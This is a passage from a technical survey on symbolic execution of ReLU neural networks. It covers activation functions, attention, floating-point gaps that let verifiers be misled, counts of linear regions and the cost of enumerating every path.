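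Antal and colleagues also treat *hard tanh*, which leaves numbers between −1 and 1 unchanged and replaces larger or smaller ones with the nearer limit. It equals −1 + max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x − 1), so two ReLUs are again enough. They also cover the *unit step*, which jumps from one constant to another. ReLUs cannot reproduce it exactly, because every ReLU network is continuous, but symbolic execution handles the jump with an ordinary if statement. The boundary must belong to only one branch, since the two branches give different values there.

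Their method represents sets of values as *stars*. A star is the set of all points c + Vα for which α lies in a polyhedron P. If α is the network's input, then c, V and P are the vector, matrix and path condition of a symbolic state. Their exact analysis works the same way for unbounded inputs, just as the theorem above covers all of ℝⁿ, but they present this case only as theory because their implementation requires bounded inputs.

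*Max pooling* returns the largest of several neighbouring values. Duan and colleagues create one piece for each value that could be the largest, bounded by the inequalities that make it at least as large as every other. An engine that compares the values in sequence needs three tests for a window of four, which gives eight possible combinations of outcomes for only four possible winners. The way the program is written can therefore change the number of paths even when the function stays the same.

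### A softmax at the end

An analysis of the predicted class can leave out a final softmax, although softmax is not piecewise affine. For the scores z₁, …, zₘ, the probability of class i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ)).

Softmax uses the same denominator for every class, and the exponential function is increasing, so the class with the largest score also has the largest probability. On each leaf the scores are affine functions of the input, and class i has the largest score where zᵢ − zⱼ ≥ 0 for every other class j. These are linear inequalities, so the inputs assigned to a class form a finite union of polyhedra.

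Questions about the probabilities themselves are harder. With two classes, p₁ ≥ 0.9 is equivalent to z₁ − z₂ ≥ ln 9, or about 2.2, which is still linear. With three or more classes, the condition becomes

exp(z₂ − z₁) + … + exp(zₘ − z₁) ≤ 1/9.

The inputs on one leaf that satisfy it form a convex set. Because the set has a curved boundary, a linear program cannot search it, but convex optimisation methods can do so numerically.

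### Smooth and gated activations

The sigmoid function 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is not affine on any interval. It also contains no if statement, so a network with only sigmoid activations is a program with a single path. Symbolic execution of this program finishes immediately and returns the whole network written out as one formula, without simplifying it. Schlüter and Nolte go further and call symbolic execution impossible in general for networks that repeatedly apply complex nonlinear functions.

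The activation functions of current language models are not piecewise linear. GELU multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and SiLU multiplies x by its sigmoid. The gated unit SwiGLU computes two affine functions of its input, applies SiLU to one and multiplies the results component by component. Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, two families of openly available models from 2025, both use forms of SwiGLU. The developers of most leading closed models don't publish their architectures in this detail.

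Replacing SiLU with ReLU would not make a gated unit piecewise affine. When the gate is on, the unit still multiplies two affine functions of the input, which gives a quadratic function. The next gated layer multiplies two of these and can reach degree four, and each further layer can double the degree again.

Approximating a smooth activation with straight segments gives a network that can be executed symbolically. The execution is complete and exact for the approximating network, but its results hold for the original network only to within the bound on the difference between the two. Using more segments reduces the error but adds branches. Gated units also require approximating multiplication, which is a function of two variables.

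### Attention

*Attention* is the operation with which a language model combines information from different positions in a text. Let xᵢ be the vector at position i, and let Q, K and V be matrices of constants. The model computes a score for each pair of positions,

sᵢⱼ = (Qxᵢ) · (Kxⱼ),

and applies softmax to the scores sᵢ₁, sᵢ₂, … to get weights aᵢ₁, aᵢ₂, …. The output at position i is the sum of the vectors Vxⱼ, each multiplied by its weight aᵢⱼ.

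The scores are already quadratic in the inputs. Softmax takes their exponentials, and the final step multiplies the results by further input-dependent vectors. Suppose a ReLU neuron follows, with weights w and bias c. Since the attention weights add up to one, and the denominator in softmax is positive, we can write the condition for the neuron to be on as

Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) · (w · Vxⱼ + c) > 0.

A second attention layer would put expressions like this inside further exponentials. The softmax in attention can't be dropped like the one at the end of a classifier, because later layers use its values and not just their order. Layer normalisation, which most language models also contain, adds a division. Its formula resembles that of batch normalisation, but it computes the mean and spread from the current input even after training.

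Some model designs leave out the softmax and use the scores directly as weights. Without normalisation, all their conditions are polynomial inequalities. In 1948, Alfred Tarski published an algorithm that decides whether any finite system of such inequalities has a real solution. (No such algorithm exists for integers, as Matiyasevich's theorem implies.) The problem is therefore solvable in principle, but the worst-case running time of known algorithms grows exponentially with the number of variables. General systems of polynomial inequalities with thousands of variables are far too large to solve in practice, although linear programs of that size are routine.

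It is not known whether problems involving exponentials are solvable even in principle. Tarski asked whether his result extends to the exponential function, and Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that it does if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true. Their theorem would cover sigmoid, SiLU and softmax, but not the exact form of GELU, which involves the area under a bell curve. Sicun Gao, Jeremy Avigad and Edmund Clarke showed in 2012 that such problems become decidable on bounded sets of inputs if answers need only be correct up to a chosen numerical tolerance. This gives up exactness, one of the two properties that symbolic execution provides for ReLU networks.

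All this applies when the input can be any real vector. But users of a language model can enter only tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the number of texts up to a given length is finite, and in principle one could run the model on each. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ texts of ten tokens.

### Exact arithmetic

A ReLU network can meet every condition so far and still differ from its tree when it runs on a real machine. Computers represent real numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of binary digits and an exponent, and round the result of each operation to a number of this form. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives two examples. In single precision (32 bits), 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0, because the format has no room for the last digit of 2²⁴ + 1, while in double precision (64 bits) it is 1. The order of operations also matters,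 since in double precision 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 0 but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 is 1.

The result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions. The theorem's proof relies on rearranging such sums when it replaces V(Wx + b) + c with (VW)x + (Vb + c). A deployed network rounds after computing Wx + b and never forms the product VW.

An engine that uses fractions instead of floating-point numbers can extract an exact tree, but only for the network as a function on the real numbers. The deployed network still rounds, so its outputs can differ from the tree's.

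Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, measured the effect of floating-point error within a single affine piece. They changed one pixel of an image by at most a millionth. No ReLU switched, so the output should have changed linearly, but it fluctuated irregularly. At this scale the deployed network isn't affine, even where the tree has a single affine formula.

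These tiny fluctuations can change a classification when two classes are almost tied. Jia and Rinard tested this on MIPVerify, a tool meant to prove that no small change to an image alters its predicted class. They trained two small ReLU networks, one on handwritten digits (MNIST) and one on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). They selected 32 images from each dataset, all of which MIPVerify confirmed were robust, and darkened each image until the tool could only just confirm its robustness. Then they searched the permitted changes for one that altered the network's prediction when it actually ran. They repeated the search for five ways of computing convolutions in PyTorch.

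Of the 320 combinations of image and implementation, 82 yielded a counterexample to the tool's claim, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10. Every implementation failed at least once on each dataset. The Winograd method, which computes convolutions faster but with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

The rate of about one in four does not apply to ordinary images, because Jia and Rinard moved their images to the edge of the provable range. MIPVerify's solver also uses floating-point arithmetic, so some of the contradictions may come from rounding in the tool rather than in the network. The experiment still shows that a claim of complete verification can be false for the program that people run.

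#### Networks that depend on their environment

Szász and colleagues separate these two sources of error. They call a verifier *theoretically sound* if its guarantees hold for the network over the real numbers, and *practically sound* if they hold for the deployed network, including any randomness in its execution. Such randomness is common because processors that add many numbers in parallel may combine them in a different order each time, so the same input can give slightly different outputs on the same machine. They prove that a common method of bounding outputs by tracking an interval for every intermediate value can miss possible results if it assumes one order of addition and the machine uses another.

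They then built networks whose behaviour depends on the precision or the order of the additions. One of them classified 98.11 per cent of the MNIST test images correctly on a graphics processor when PyTorch processed ten images at a time. Its accuracy was 0.11 per cent when PyTorch processed one image at a time, with the same weights and on the same kind of processor.

Next they ran ten configurations of well-known verifiers on four such networks. The verifiers should not have guaranteed the result for any of the first 100 test images, because each network could get any of them wrong in some environment.

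| What the network's behaviour depends on | Configurations that wrongly gave guarantees |
|---|---|
| Precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easiest case | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, intermediate case | 6 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest case | 10 of 10 |

Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes in the intermediate case to luck. In the hardest case, the network behaved normally in all eight environments in which they ran it. Its failure is possible under the rules of floating-point arithmetic, but they did not observe it. More importantly, they designed all four networks to mislead verifiers, so the results matter a great deal to someone who has to approve a network from an untrusted source, but they are weak evidence that an ordinarily trained network changes its behaviour when it moves to another machine.

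Jia and Rinard's work has been described as a narrower attack that succeeds only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precision. It is still the better guide to ordinary networks, because its main experiment used unmodified networks from normal robust training.

#### Closing the gap

A safety margin, such as verifying the network for changes of up to 0.1 but claiming robustness only up to 0.09999, may not fix the problem. Jia and Rinard reject this approach because nothing guarantees that the margin is large enough, and someone who controls the weights can magnify the rounding error.

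For sums, numerical analysts have long had a margin that is proven to cover the rounding error. In single precision, each operation has a relative error of at most 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. If a neuron adds n products in any order, the total error is at most about n × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values, provided that no number becomes too large or too small for the format. For a thousand products of size one, the bound is about 0.06, though the actual error is usually far smaller.

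Rounding can put a neuron on the wrong branch only if its pre-activation is close to zero, where ReLU's two branches give almost the same value because the function is continuous. The error therefore passes through the ReLU without growing, though later weights may magnify it. With a unit step instead of ReLU, even a tiny rounding error could change the neuron's output by 1. If the accumulated error in each class score is at most δ, the tree predicts the deployed network's class correctly wherever the winning score leads by more than 2δ.

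Such bounds hold only for the method of computation they assume. Jia and Rinard note that using the Winograd method or a chip with lower precision would invalidate the guarantee or require a new analysis, and they ask developers of verifiers to state which implementations their results cover. Szász and colleagues expect practically sound verifiers to need strong assumptions about the environment, preferably a fixed order of operations that the verifier follows exactly, but they do not offer such a verifier. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same problem for another type of robustness guarantee.

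Another option is to change the network so that rounding errors can be removed. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting all activations to multiples of a number s₀ and all weights to multiples of s₁. Every exact sum is then a multiple of s₀s₁. If the computed sum is off by at most E and s₀s₁ > 2E, rounding it to the nearest multiple of s₀s₁ recovers the exact sum. However, the resulting network is coarser, and researchers know less about how to train such networks to be robust. Rounding the activations back to multiples of s₀ can also add many branches, because a rounding function has a separate constant piece for each value it can return.

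*TAO* (2025) assumes instead that different machines will produce slightly different results. Its protocol accepts a computation if the result lies within error limits set for each operation, and traces a disputed result to the single operation that caused it. This can establish that someone ran a particular network honestly, but not how the network behaves on other inputs.

Finally, one can analyse the floating-point program itself, bit by bit, instead of a real-number model of it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports results for eight general-purpose program verifiers on 912 tasks. Without added models of the mathematical library functions, CBMC solved the most tasks, 371, but returned 121 wrong verdicts, while ESBMC returned none and solved 162. ESBMC ran out of time on 539 tasks and out of memory on the other 211.

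## How many feasible paths a network has

A network with N neurons can have up to 2^N leaves, but the seven-neuron network has only 13 of a possible 128. How close a network comes to the limit depends on its number of inputs, how its neurons are arranged in layers, and its weights. *The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures* describes the number of regions a network can represent as exponential in its number of neurons. This applies to the best possible choice of weights, and the number is usually much smaller with random or trained weights and only a few inputs.

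### Six definitions of a region

*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman) compares 22 papers and finds six definitions of a region, which can give different totals for the same network. The table applies them to the seven-neuron network and to a six-neuron network from that paper, which computes max(−y, min(0, −x)) from inputs x and y. A set is "full-dimensional" if it has an area when there are two inputs, a volume when there are three, and so on.

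| Definition | What counts as one region | Seven neurons | Six neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation region | all inputs with the same activation pattern | 24 | 7 |
| Proper activation region | the same, but only if full-dimensional | 13 | 5 |
| Convex region | one polyhedron in the smallest division into polyhedra that meet along whole faces and have one affine formula each | 10 | 4 |
| Open connected region | a largest connected open set with one affine formula | 10 | 3 |
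| Closed connected region | the same for closed full-dimensional sets | 10 | 3 |
| Affine region | a largest full-dimensional set with one affine formula, connected or not | 10 | 3 |

The numbers can never rise from one row to the next.

To check the 24, write p for a + 2b and q for a − 2b. The first layer's pre-activations are then p, q, −p and −q, so its pattern depends only on whether p and q are positive, zero or negative. In the second layer, the first neuron is on when |p| + |q| > 2, the second when p > 6, and the third when q < −6. Counting the possible second-layer patterns in each of the nine cases gives:

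| | q > 0 | q = 0 | q < 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p > 0 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| p = 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| p < 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The nine numbers add up to 24. The four corners are the right, top, bottom and left sectors, which contain the 13 full-dimensional regions. Of the other 11 regions, ten are parts of lines and one is the origin. The four full-dimensional regions with output 0 join into the rectangle around the origin, which leaves ten full-dimensional regions. These are all convex and fit together edge to edge, so the last four definitions agree.

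The definitions give different counts for the six-neuron network, which has only three formulas: 0, −x and −y. The formula −y applies everywhere below the x-axis and also in the wedge above it where y ≤ x. Together these form a region with an angle of 225 degrees, which isn't convex, so the third definition needs two polyhedra to cover it. The last three definitions differ only for more unusual shapes. Another function in the same paper has nine open connected regions, eight closed ones and seven affine ones.

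The leaves of a symbolic execution tree can match several of these definitions, depending on how the tree is built. A literal execution of the seven-neuron program has one leaf for each activation region, and Schlüter and Nolte's printed tree has one for each proper activation region. Merging equal leaves gives one for each affine region.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, show that for almost all weights, most full-dimensional activation regions have different formulas, so the number of these regions is close to the number of open connected regions. An exception is when a whole layer is off, as in the rectangle above. Below, "region" means a full-dimensional activation region unless stated otherwise.

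The seven-neuron network is also unusual because its first and third neurons both switch on the line a + 2b = 0. If we change the third neuron's pre-activation from −a − 2b to −a − 2.1b, the lines separate, with two thin wedges between them, and the first layer has six regions instead of four. *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* proves that for almost every choice of weights in a network without biases, a small enough change to the weights leaves the set of full-dimensional patterns the same.

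### One hidden layer

In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches along a hyperplane, which is a point for one input, a line for two, and a plane for three. Counting the regions of a network with N hidden neurons therefore means counting the pieces into which N hyperplanes divide the input space. Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio started from this old geometrical problem in *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013).

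Let r(N, n) be the number of pieces for N hyperplanes in n dimensions, and suppose the hyperplanes are in general position, so that none are parallel and no more than n of them meet in a point. Add the last hyperplane to the other N − 1. It is itself a space of n − 1 dimensions, and the others divide it into r(N − 1, n − 1) parts. Each part splits one existing piece in two. Therefore

r(N, n) = r(N − 1, n) + r(N − 1, n − 1).

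With no hyperplanes there is one piece, and a space of dimension zero always has one piece. Binomial coefficients obey the same kind of recursion, and the solution is

r(N, n) = C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n),

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of N.

Ten neurons and two inputs give 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 regions, compared with 1,024 conceivable patterns. With twenty neurons there are 211 regions and over a million patterns. The weights don't matter as long as the hyperplanes are in general position, and randomly drawn weights put them there with probability 1. (For hyperplanes in special position the formula gives only an upper limit, and computing the exact number can be very hard.)

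The number of feasible patterns depends much more strongly on the number of inputs than these examples show. For fixed n and large N, the last term dominates and the sum is about N^n/n!, so the number of inputs is the exponent. If there are at least as many inputs as neurons, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and equals 2^N. Every pattern is then feasible, because when the weight vectors are linearly independent, any choice of pre-activations can be produced by some input. Even with twice as many neurons as inputs, more than half of all patterns are feasible.

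### How depth multiplies regions

Because the boundaries of later neurons can bend, they can cross the same line through the input space many times, which a hyperplane can't do. A function with one input shows how far this can go:

T(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 1/2).

Between 0 and 1, the function's graph is shaped like a tent, rising from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2 and falling back to 0 at x = 1. One layer of two neurons computes the function.

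A second copy of the same layer can take this output as its input. As x goes from 0 to 1/2, the first layer's output rises from 0 to 1, so the second layer's output forms a complete tent. It forms another as x goes from 1/2 to 1 and the first layer's output falls back to 0. The result has four affine pieces, with breaks at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. Each piece again covers the whole interval from 0 to 1, so a third copy produces eight. After L layers there are 2L neurons and 2^L pieces on the unit interval.

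Ten layers, with 20 neurons in total, therefore give 1,024 pieces, whereas a single hidden layer of 20 neurons gives at most 21. Matus Telgarsky used this map in 2015 to show that shallow networks need exponentially many neurons to match some deep ones. The 2^L pieces correspond to only 2^L of the 4^L conceivable patterns, because inside the interval the first neuron of each layer is on except at isolated points, and only the second switches.

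The construction depends on the exact size of the weights. If we halve the two output weights to 1 and −2, the tent's maximum height is 1/2. The second neuron of the next layer then never turns on, and the network has two pieces on the interval however many layers it has.

#### A lower bound on the maximum

Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues extended the folding idea to several inputs in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014). Suppose hidden layer l has nₗ neurons, at least as many as there are inputs. Divide the neurons into n groups, one per input, and let each group fold its coordinate into ⌊nₗ/n⌋ segments (the brackets mean rounding down). The layer then maps ⌊nₗ/n⌋ⁿ boxes onto the same cube. Whatever later layers draw inside the cube appears in every box. If the last hidden layer cuts the cube with hyperplanes in general position, the total is

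⌊n₁/n⌋ⁿ · … · ⌊n_{L−1}/n⌋ⁿ · r(n_L, n).

With suitable weights, a ReLU network with two inputs and five layers of 20 neurons has at least 100⁴ · 211 linear regions, or about 2 × 10¹⁰. A network with two inputs and the same 100 neurons in a single layer has at most 5,051.

The bound for the seven-neuron network's layer sizes is 2² · 7 = 28, about twice the 13 regions the network has. The first layer folds the plane. The outputs of its first and third neurons add up to |p|, and those of the other two add up to |q|, so the four sectors can lie on top of one another. The first neuron of the second layer uses both sums, so its boundary appears in all four sectors, as the four sides of the rectangle. The other two neurons each use only one first-layer output, so their boundaries appear in two sectors each. If all three second-layer neurons used both |p| and |q|, they could divide each of the four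 sectors into seven regions in the same way, for a total of 28.

Folding also means that the pieces aren't independent. Alexandr and Montúfar (2025) point out in *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* that the number of linear regions can be exponential in the number of parameters, so the regions' formulas must satisfy many common constraints. The seven-neuron network shows one of them. When the second neuron in its second layer turns on, the formula changes from −2a + 2 to a + 6b − 16 in the right sector and from −4b + 2 to 3a + 2b − 16 in the top sector. Both changes add 3(a + 2b − 6), the neuron's output weight times its pre-activation.

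#### An upper bound

A simple upper bound follows from the formula for one layer. Within any region of the earlier layers, the inputs to layer l are affine functions of the network's input, so its neurons switch along ordinary hyperplanes there. The layer therefore divides each existing region into at most r(nₗ, n) parts, and the whole network has at most

r(n₁, n) · r(n₂, n) · … · r(n_L, n)

regions. For the seven-neuron network this is 11 · 7 = 77.

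Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam improved on this in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017). If only k neurons of a layer are on in some region, the layer's outputs vary in at most k directions there, and later layers can divide the region only as they could divide a k-dimensional space. Their bound is the sum of the products

C(n₁, j₁) · C(n₂, j₂) · … · C(n_L, j_L)

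over all whole numbers j₁, …, j_L for which each jₗ lies between 0 and the smallest of n, nₗ and the differences nₖ − jₖ for the earlier layers k.

The improvement matters most in networks with many inputs and narrow layers. For a network that takes the 784 pixels of an MNIST image and has two layers of eleven neurons, the simple product gives 2²², or 4,194,304, which rules out no activation patterns. The refined bound requires j₁ + j₂ to be at most 11, which reduces the total to 2,449,868.

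When the input is one-dimensional and every layer has at least two neurons, the refined bound reduces to (n₁ + 1) · … · (n_L + 1). Serra and Ramalingam note in *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (2018) that this bound is tight, meaning that some networks reach it.

Serra and colleagues also counted regions in trained MNIST networks with 22 neurons split between two hidden layers. They trained ten networks for each possible split and counted all regions that contain points with pixel values between 0 and 1. Their bound was lower than the earlier ones for these networks. According to Stargalla and colleagues, however, the bound applies to full-dimensional activation regions, while the counting program also includes thin ones. In the seven-neuron network, the bound would apply to the 13 full-dimensional regions, while the program would count 24 regions.

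Both bounds can grow exponentially with depth. For a fixed number of inputs and layers, though, the upper bound grows only polynomially with width. The worst case grows exponentially with the number of neurons when the added neurons form new layers, or when the number of inputs also grows.

### What random networks have on average

The tent network needs every layer to fit the one before it. Hanin and Rolnick asked how many regions a network has if nobody arranges its weights in this way. They treated the weights and biases as random and proved an upper bound on the average. It applies to feed-forward ReLU networks with one output and no shared weights, on these conditions:

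- The weights have a joint probability density, and so do the biases once the weights are known. This excludes exact coincidences such as two neurons that always share a boundary.
- No neuron is too steep on average. For a constant C₁, the average of the m-th power of the gradient's length is at most C₁^m at every input and for every m.
- The biases are spread out. For a constant C₂, the joint density of any k biases, given all other weights and biases, is at most C₂^k.

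Then there is a constant T, which depends only on C₁ and C₂, such that in every sufficiently large cube the average number of regions per unit of volume is at most

(T·N)^n / n! if N ≥ n, and 2^N if N ≤ n.

The number of layers does not appear in the bound.

The case of a single input varying over an interval of length s shows where the bound comes from. A new region begins only where some neuron switches, so the number of regions is at most one more than the total number of switches. Without its bias, a neuron's pre-activation is a curve over the interval, and the neuron switches each time the curve crosses a height determined by the bias. A curve can cross many heights many times only if it rises and falls a lot. Its total movement is at most C₁·s on average, and the probability density of the bias is at most C₂. The average number of switches per neuron is therefore at most C₁·C₂·s, and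 the average number of regions for N neurons is at most 1 + N·C₁·C₂·s.

This argument does not apply to the tent network. Its slope after L layers is 2^L or −2^L, so no single C₁ works for every depth. A curve with small slopes could also cross one level many times, but this would matter only if the bias were exactly at that level, and random biases rarely are.

The theorem limits the density of regions but not their total number over the whole input space. Hanin and Rolnick offer a heuristic argument for the total. In a wide network with standard random weights, the directions in which neurons switch within a region have the same distribution in every layer. Each neuron should therefore add about as many regions as it would in the first layer. This suggests that a deep network with N neurons has on average at most about N^n/n! regions, as does a network with all N neurons in one layer.

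The networks for ACAS Xu, an experimental aircraft collision-avoidance system often used as a test case for verification, illustrate the size of the gap between typical and worst cases. They have n = 5 and six layers of 50 neurons, so N = 300.

| Quantity | Value for 5 inputs and 6 layers of 50 neurons |
|---|---|
| Conceivable patterns, 2³⁰⁰ | 2 × 10⁹⁰ |
| Upper bound of Serra and colleagues | 2 × 10³⁸ |
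| Lower bound on the maximum, by folding | 2 × 10³¹ |
| Typical number, 300⁵/5! | 2 × 10¹⁰ |

The typical number is smaller than the number of patterns by a factor of 10⁸⁰, but it is still 20 billion.

For an image network with 784 inputs and fewer than 784 neurons, the theorem's second case applies, and the bound is again 2^N. The actual number of regions can also be exponential. If the first layer has m ≤ 784 neurons with linearly independent weight vectors, all 2^m of its patterns occur somewhere in the input space, so the whole network has at least 2^m regions. A first layer of 100 such neurons gives at least 10³⁰ regions, though some of them may contain no point with valid pixel values.

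An average also doesn't exclude rare networks with many more regions, although at most one in a hundred can have more than a hundred times the average. Convolutional networks share weights, and Hanin and Rolnick expected similar results for them but did not check the details. The most important gap is that nothing guarantees C₁ stays moderate during training, although they argue that it is moderate in sufficiently wide networks with standard random weights.

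### Counts during training

Hanin and Rolnick therefore counted regions in networks during training. For MNIST, they counted the regions on planes through the origin and two random training images. To find the regions in a plane, they added the neurons one by one and split each polygon that a neuron's boundary crossed. On a plane, the formula predicts about N²/2 regions, or 1,800 for a network with three layers of 20 neurons. The counts began close to the prediction, dipped slightly early in training and then recovered. They never grew exponentially during the 20 epochs (passes through the training data). Each result is an average over ten training runs with five planes each.

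They also tried to increase the number of regions by training networks on complicated tasks. They trained one network, with three layers of 32 neurons, on MNIST images with some labels replaced at random. Along lines through the origin and an image, the theory predicts about as many regions as neurons, here 96. More random labels led to slightly more regions, but the count stayed near the prediction. They trained another network of the same size to memorise random labels for points in a plane. It started with about 4,608 regions, and this number rose by no more than a small constant factor as the network memorised more.

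Such a line could in principle meet many more regions. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *Expressivity Saturation* that a line segment in an input space of any dimension meets at most (n₁ + 1) · … · (n_L + 1) affine pieces. For three layers of 32 neurons each, this bound is 35,937, compared with the roughly 96 measured. They also trained three-layer networks to reproduce functions of one variable with a known number of pieces. By their bound, a function with four pieces needs at least two neurons, but the smallest network that learned it reliably had 108.

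Their results in two dimensions varied more than Hanin and Rolnick's. They trained networks with three layers of 32 neurons on random points with random labels, then counted every region that meets the square where both coordinates run from −1 to 1. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Training points | Before training | After 10,000 epochs | After 50,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,151 | 1,950 | 2,436 |
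| 500 | 1,151 | 3,929 | 4,229 |
| 1,000 | 1,153 | 2,774 | 3,152 |
| 5,000 | 1,151 | 452 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 1,152 | 68 | 41 |

With 500 training points, the number of regions almost quadrupled during training. With 10,000, it fell to a small fraction of its starting value, and the network failed to form a useful decision boundary. With 5,000, the number still fell when Qi and colleagues changed the initialisation or the optimiser, although changing the optimiser left 962 regions instead of 452. For a network with three inputs, 100 epochs of training on 100,000 points cut the number of regions in a cube from 12,657 to 6,163, while training on 10,000 points left it almost unchanged.

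The count in the square can fall because regions move out of it, even if the total over the whole plane does not fall. The starting counts also vary surprisingly little, with a standard deviation of at most three regions. Since the number of regions in a deep network depends on its weights, the five runs may not have started from independently drawn weights. Still, every count in the table is far below the worst case, and memorising more data can leave a network with fewer regions.

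### What a slice leaves out

An MNIST slice is a plane in a 784-dimensional space. Counting the regions on a slice gives an exact total for that plane but doesn't determine how many regions the whole space has. With one hidden layer of 96 neurons in general position, almost any plane meets 1 + 96 + 4,560 = 4,657 regions, while the whole space has 2⁹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁸. A slice count close to N²/2 is therefore compatible with every pattern being feasible.

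The argument about the first layer shows that the network with three layers of 32 neurons has at least 2³² regions, or over four billion, if that layer's weight vectors are linearly independent. Hanin and Rolnick asked how much complexity depth adds along a plane, and their counts of a few thousand regions show that it adds little. Those counts are consistent with the larger total because they include only the regions that the plane crosses. Someone who wants to execute all paths needs the count for the whole input space, or at least for the part that contains valid inputs.

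The planes also contain few realistic images, because most points on each plane are blends or rescaled versions of its two training images. The regions that matter for actual data form a different, small set. The 60,000 training images of MNIST lie in at most 60,000 regions, however many the network has.

### Complete counts for trained networks

When a network has only a few inputs, researchers can count all the regions of its input space. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, trained networks to separate three clusters of artificial data, then listed all their regions by moving from each region to its neighbours. Their results can be used to test directly whether a deep network has about as many regions as a shallow one with the same number of neurons. In the table, "one layer" is the value of r(N, n) for the same total number of neurons.

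| Network | One layer, 4 inputs | Counted, 4 inputs | One layer, 5 inputs | Counted, 5 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 16 | 41,449 | 42,243 | 242,825 | 269,000 |
| 3 layers of 16 | 213,053 | 223,000 | 1,925,357 | 1,780,000 |
| 4 layers of 16 | 679,121 | 624,000 | 8,303,633 | 5,030,000 |
| 4 layers of 8 | 41,449 | 35,767 | 242,825 | 182,000 |
| 4 layers of 4 | 2,517 | 448 | 6,885 | 1,207 |

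With 16 neurons per layer, the formula is within about ten per cent of the average count in five of the six cases, but overestimates it by about two thirds in the sixth, the deepest network with five inputs. For four inputs and four layers of 16 neurons, the worst-case bounds place the maximum number of regions between 4 × 10¹⁰ and 4 × 10¹³, so the trained networks have less than a ten-thousandth of the regions their architecture allows.

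Narrow networks have even fewer feasible paths than the formula predicts. Those with four layers of four neurons have less than a fifth of the predicted number. This fits the reasoning behind the refined upper bound. If two of a layer's four neurons are off, all later layers can vary in only two dimensions, and if all four are off, later layers can't vary at all. The heuristic argument for N^n/n! also assumes wide layers.

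The networks with a single hidden layer provide a check on the counting. For 16 neurons and four inputs, the formula gives 2,517 regions, and every search found that number. For five inputs it gives 6,885, but the average count was 6,884.87, so a few searches must have found slightly too few regions, perhaps because of rounding in the solver.

Individual regions stay simple even as their number rises steeply. Gaines and Bi prove that for almost all weights, the average region has at most 2n faces for n inputs, regardless of the network's width and depth. In the networks with four inputs and 64 neurons, a region had 7.85 faces on average. A complete path condition for these networks lists 64 inequalities, one for each neuron, but on average fewer than eight form the region's boundary.

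Gaines and Bi's experiments on real data show how soon complete counts become impossible. One of their networks predicts California house prices from eight features and has 128 neurons. The one-layer formula gives about 1.5 × 10¹² regions for a network of this size. They stopped their search after eight million, which would be about one region in 190,000.

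## What it costs to enumerate every path

The time a complete search takes depends mostly on the number of feasible paths, but also on the work per path, most of which is solving linear programs. The main algorithms visit the paths in different orders, which affects how many linear programs they solve, how much memory they use and how well they run in parallel.

### Depth first or layer by layer

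A depth-first engine follows one path to its leaf before starting another. It keeps a sample input for the current path, and the first sample can be any input.

1. At an affine layer, it updates W and b.
2. At a neuron, the sample input identifies one feasible branch, as described earlier.
3. It solves a linear program to find out whether the other branch is feasible too. If so, it saves that branch, with the solver's solution as its sample input.
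4. It continues along the first branch.
5. At a leaf, it records the path condition and the affine function, then returns to the branch it saved last.

On the seven-neuron network, this procedure reaches the seven tests in 1, 2, 4, 4, 4, 8 and 10 different states, respectively (ignoring the thin regions). It therefore solves 33 linear programs to find the 13 leaves, whereas checking every complete pattern separately would take 128. In general, the engine solves at most N linear programs per leaf for a network with N neurons, and usually far fewer because many leaves share the beginning of their paths. It also needs little working memory because it never stores more than one branch per neuron at a time.

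Layer-by-layer execution extends all paths through one layer before starting the next. For each feasible path so far, the engine tries every combination of signs in the new layer and keeps the feasible ones. The seven-neuron network has 16 combinations in the first layer, of which four are feasible, and each of these has eight continuations in the second. That makes 16 + 32 = 48 checks, more than checking after every neuron would take. But the checks within a layer don't depend on one another, so many processors can share them. The method also needs more memory, because the engine has to hold every feasible path of a layer at once.

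### An experiment with 19 and 38 neurons

In *Neural Network Verification with DSE* (dynamic symbolic execution), Böing, Howar and colleagues (2022) measured how much early checking saves. They translated two ReLU networks into programs and enumerated the paths with the SMT solver Z3 on a server with 72 processors. They compared ways of enumerating paths on the smaller network, which had 19 ReLUs. On the larger one, which had 38, they compared enumeration with giving a solver the whole network and the property as a single problem.

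| Task | ReLUs | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|
| Enumerate all patterns, then check each | 19 | unfinished after 5 days |
| Enumerate layer by layer | 19 | 5 hours |
| Enumerate layer by layer, in parallel | 19 | 50 minutes |
| Enumerate layer by layer, in parallel | 38 | 15 hours |
| Check one property on the enumerated paths, in parallel | 38 | 5 minutes 25 seconds |
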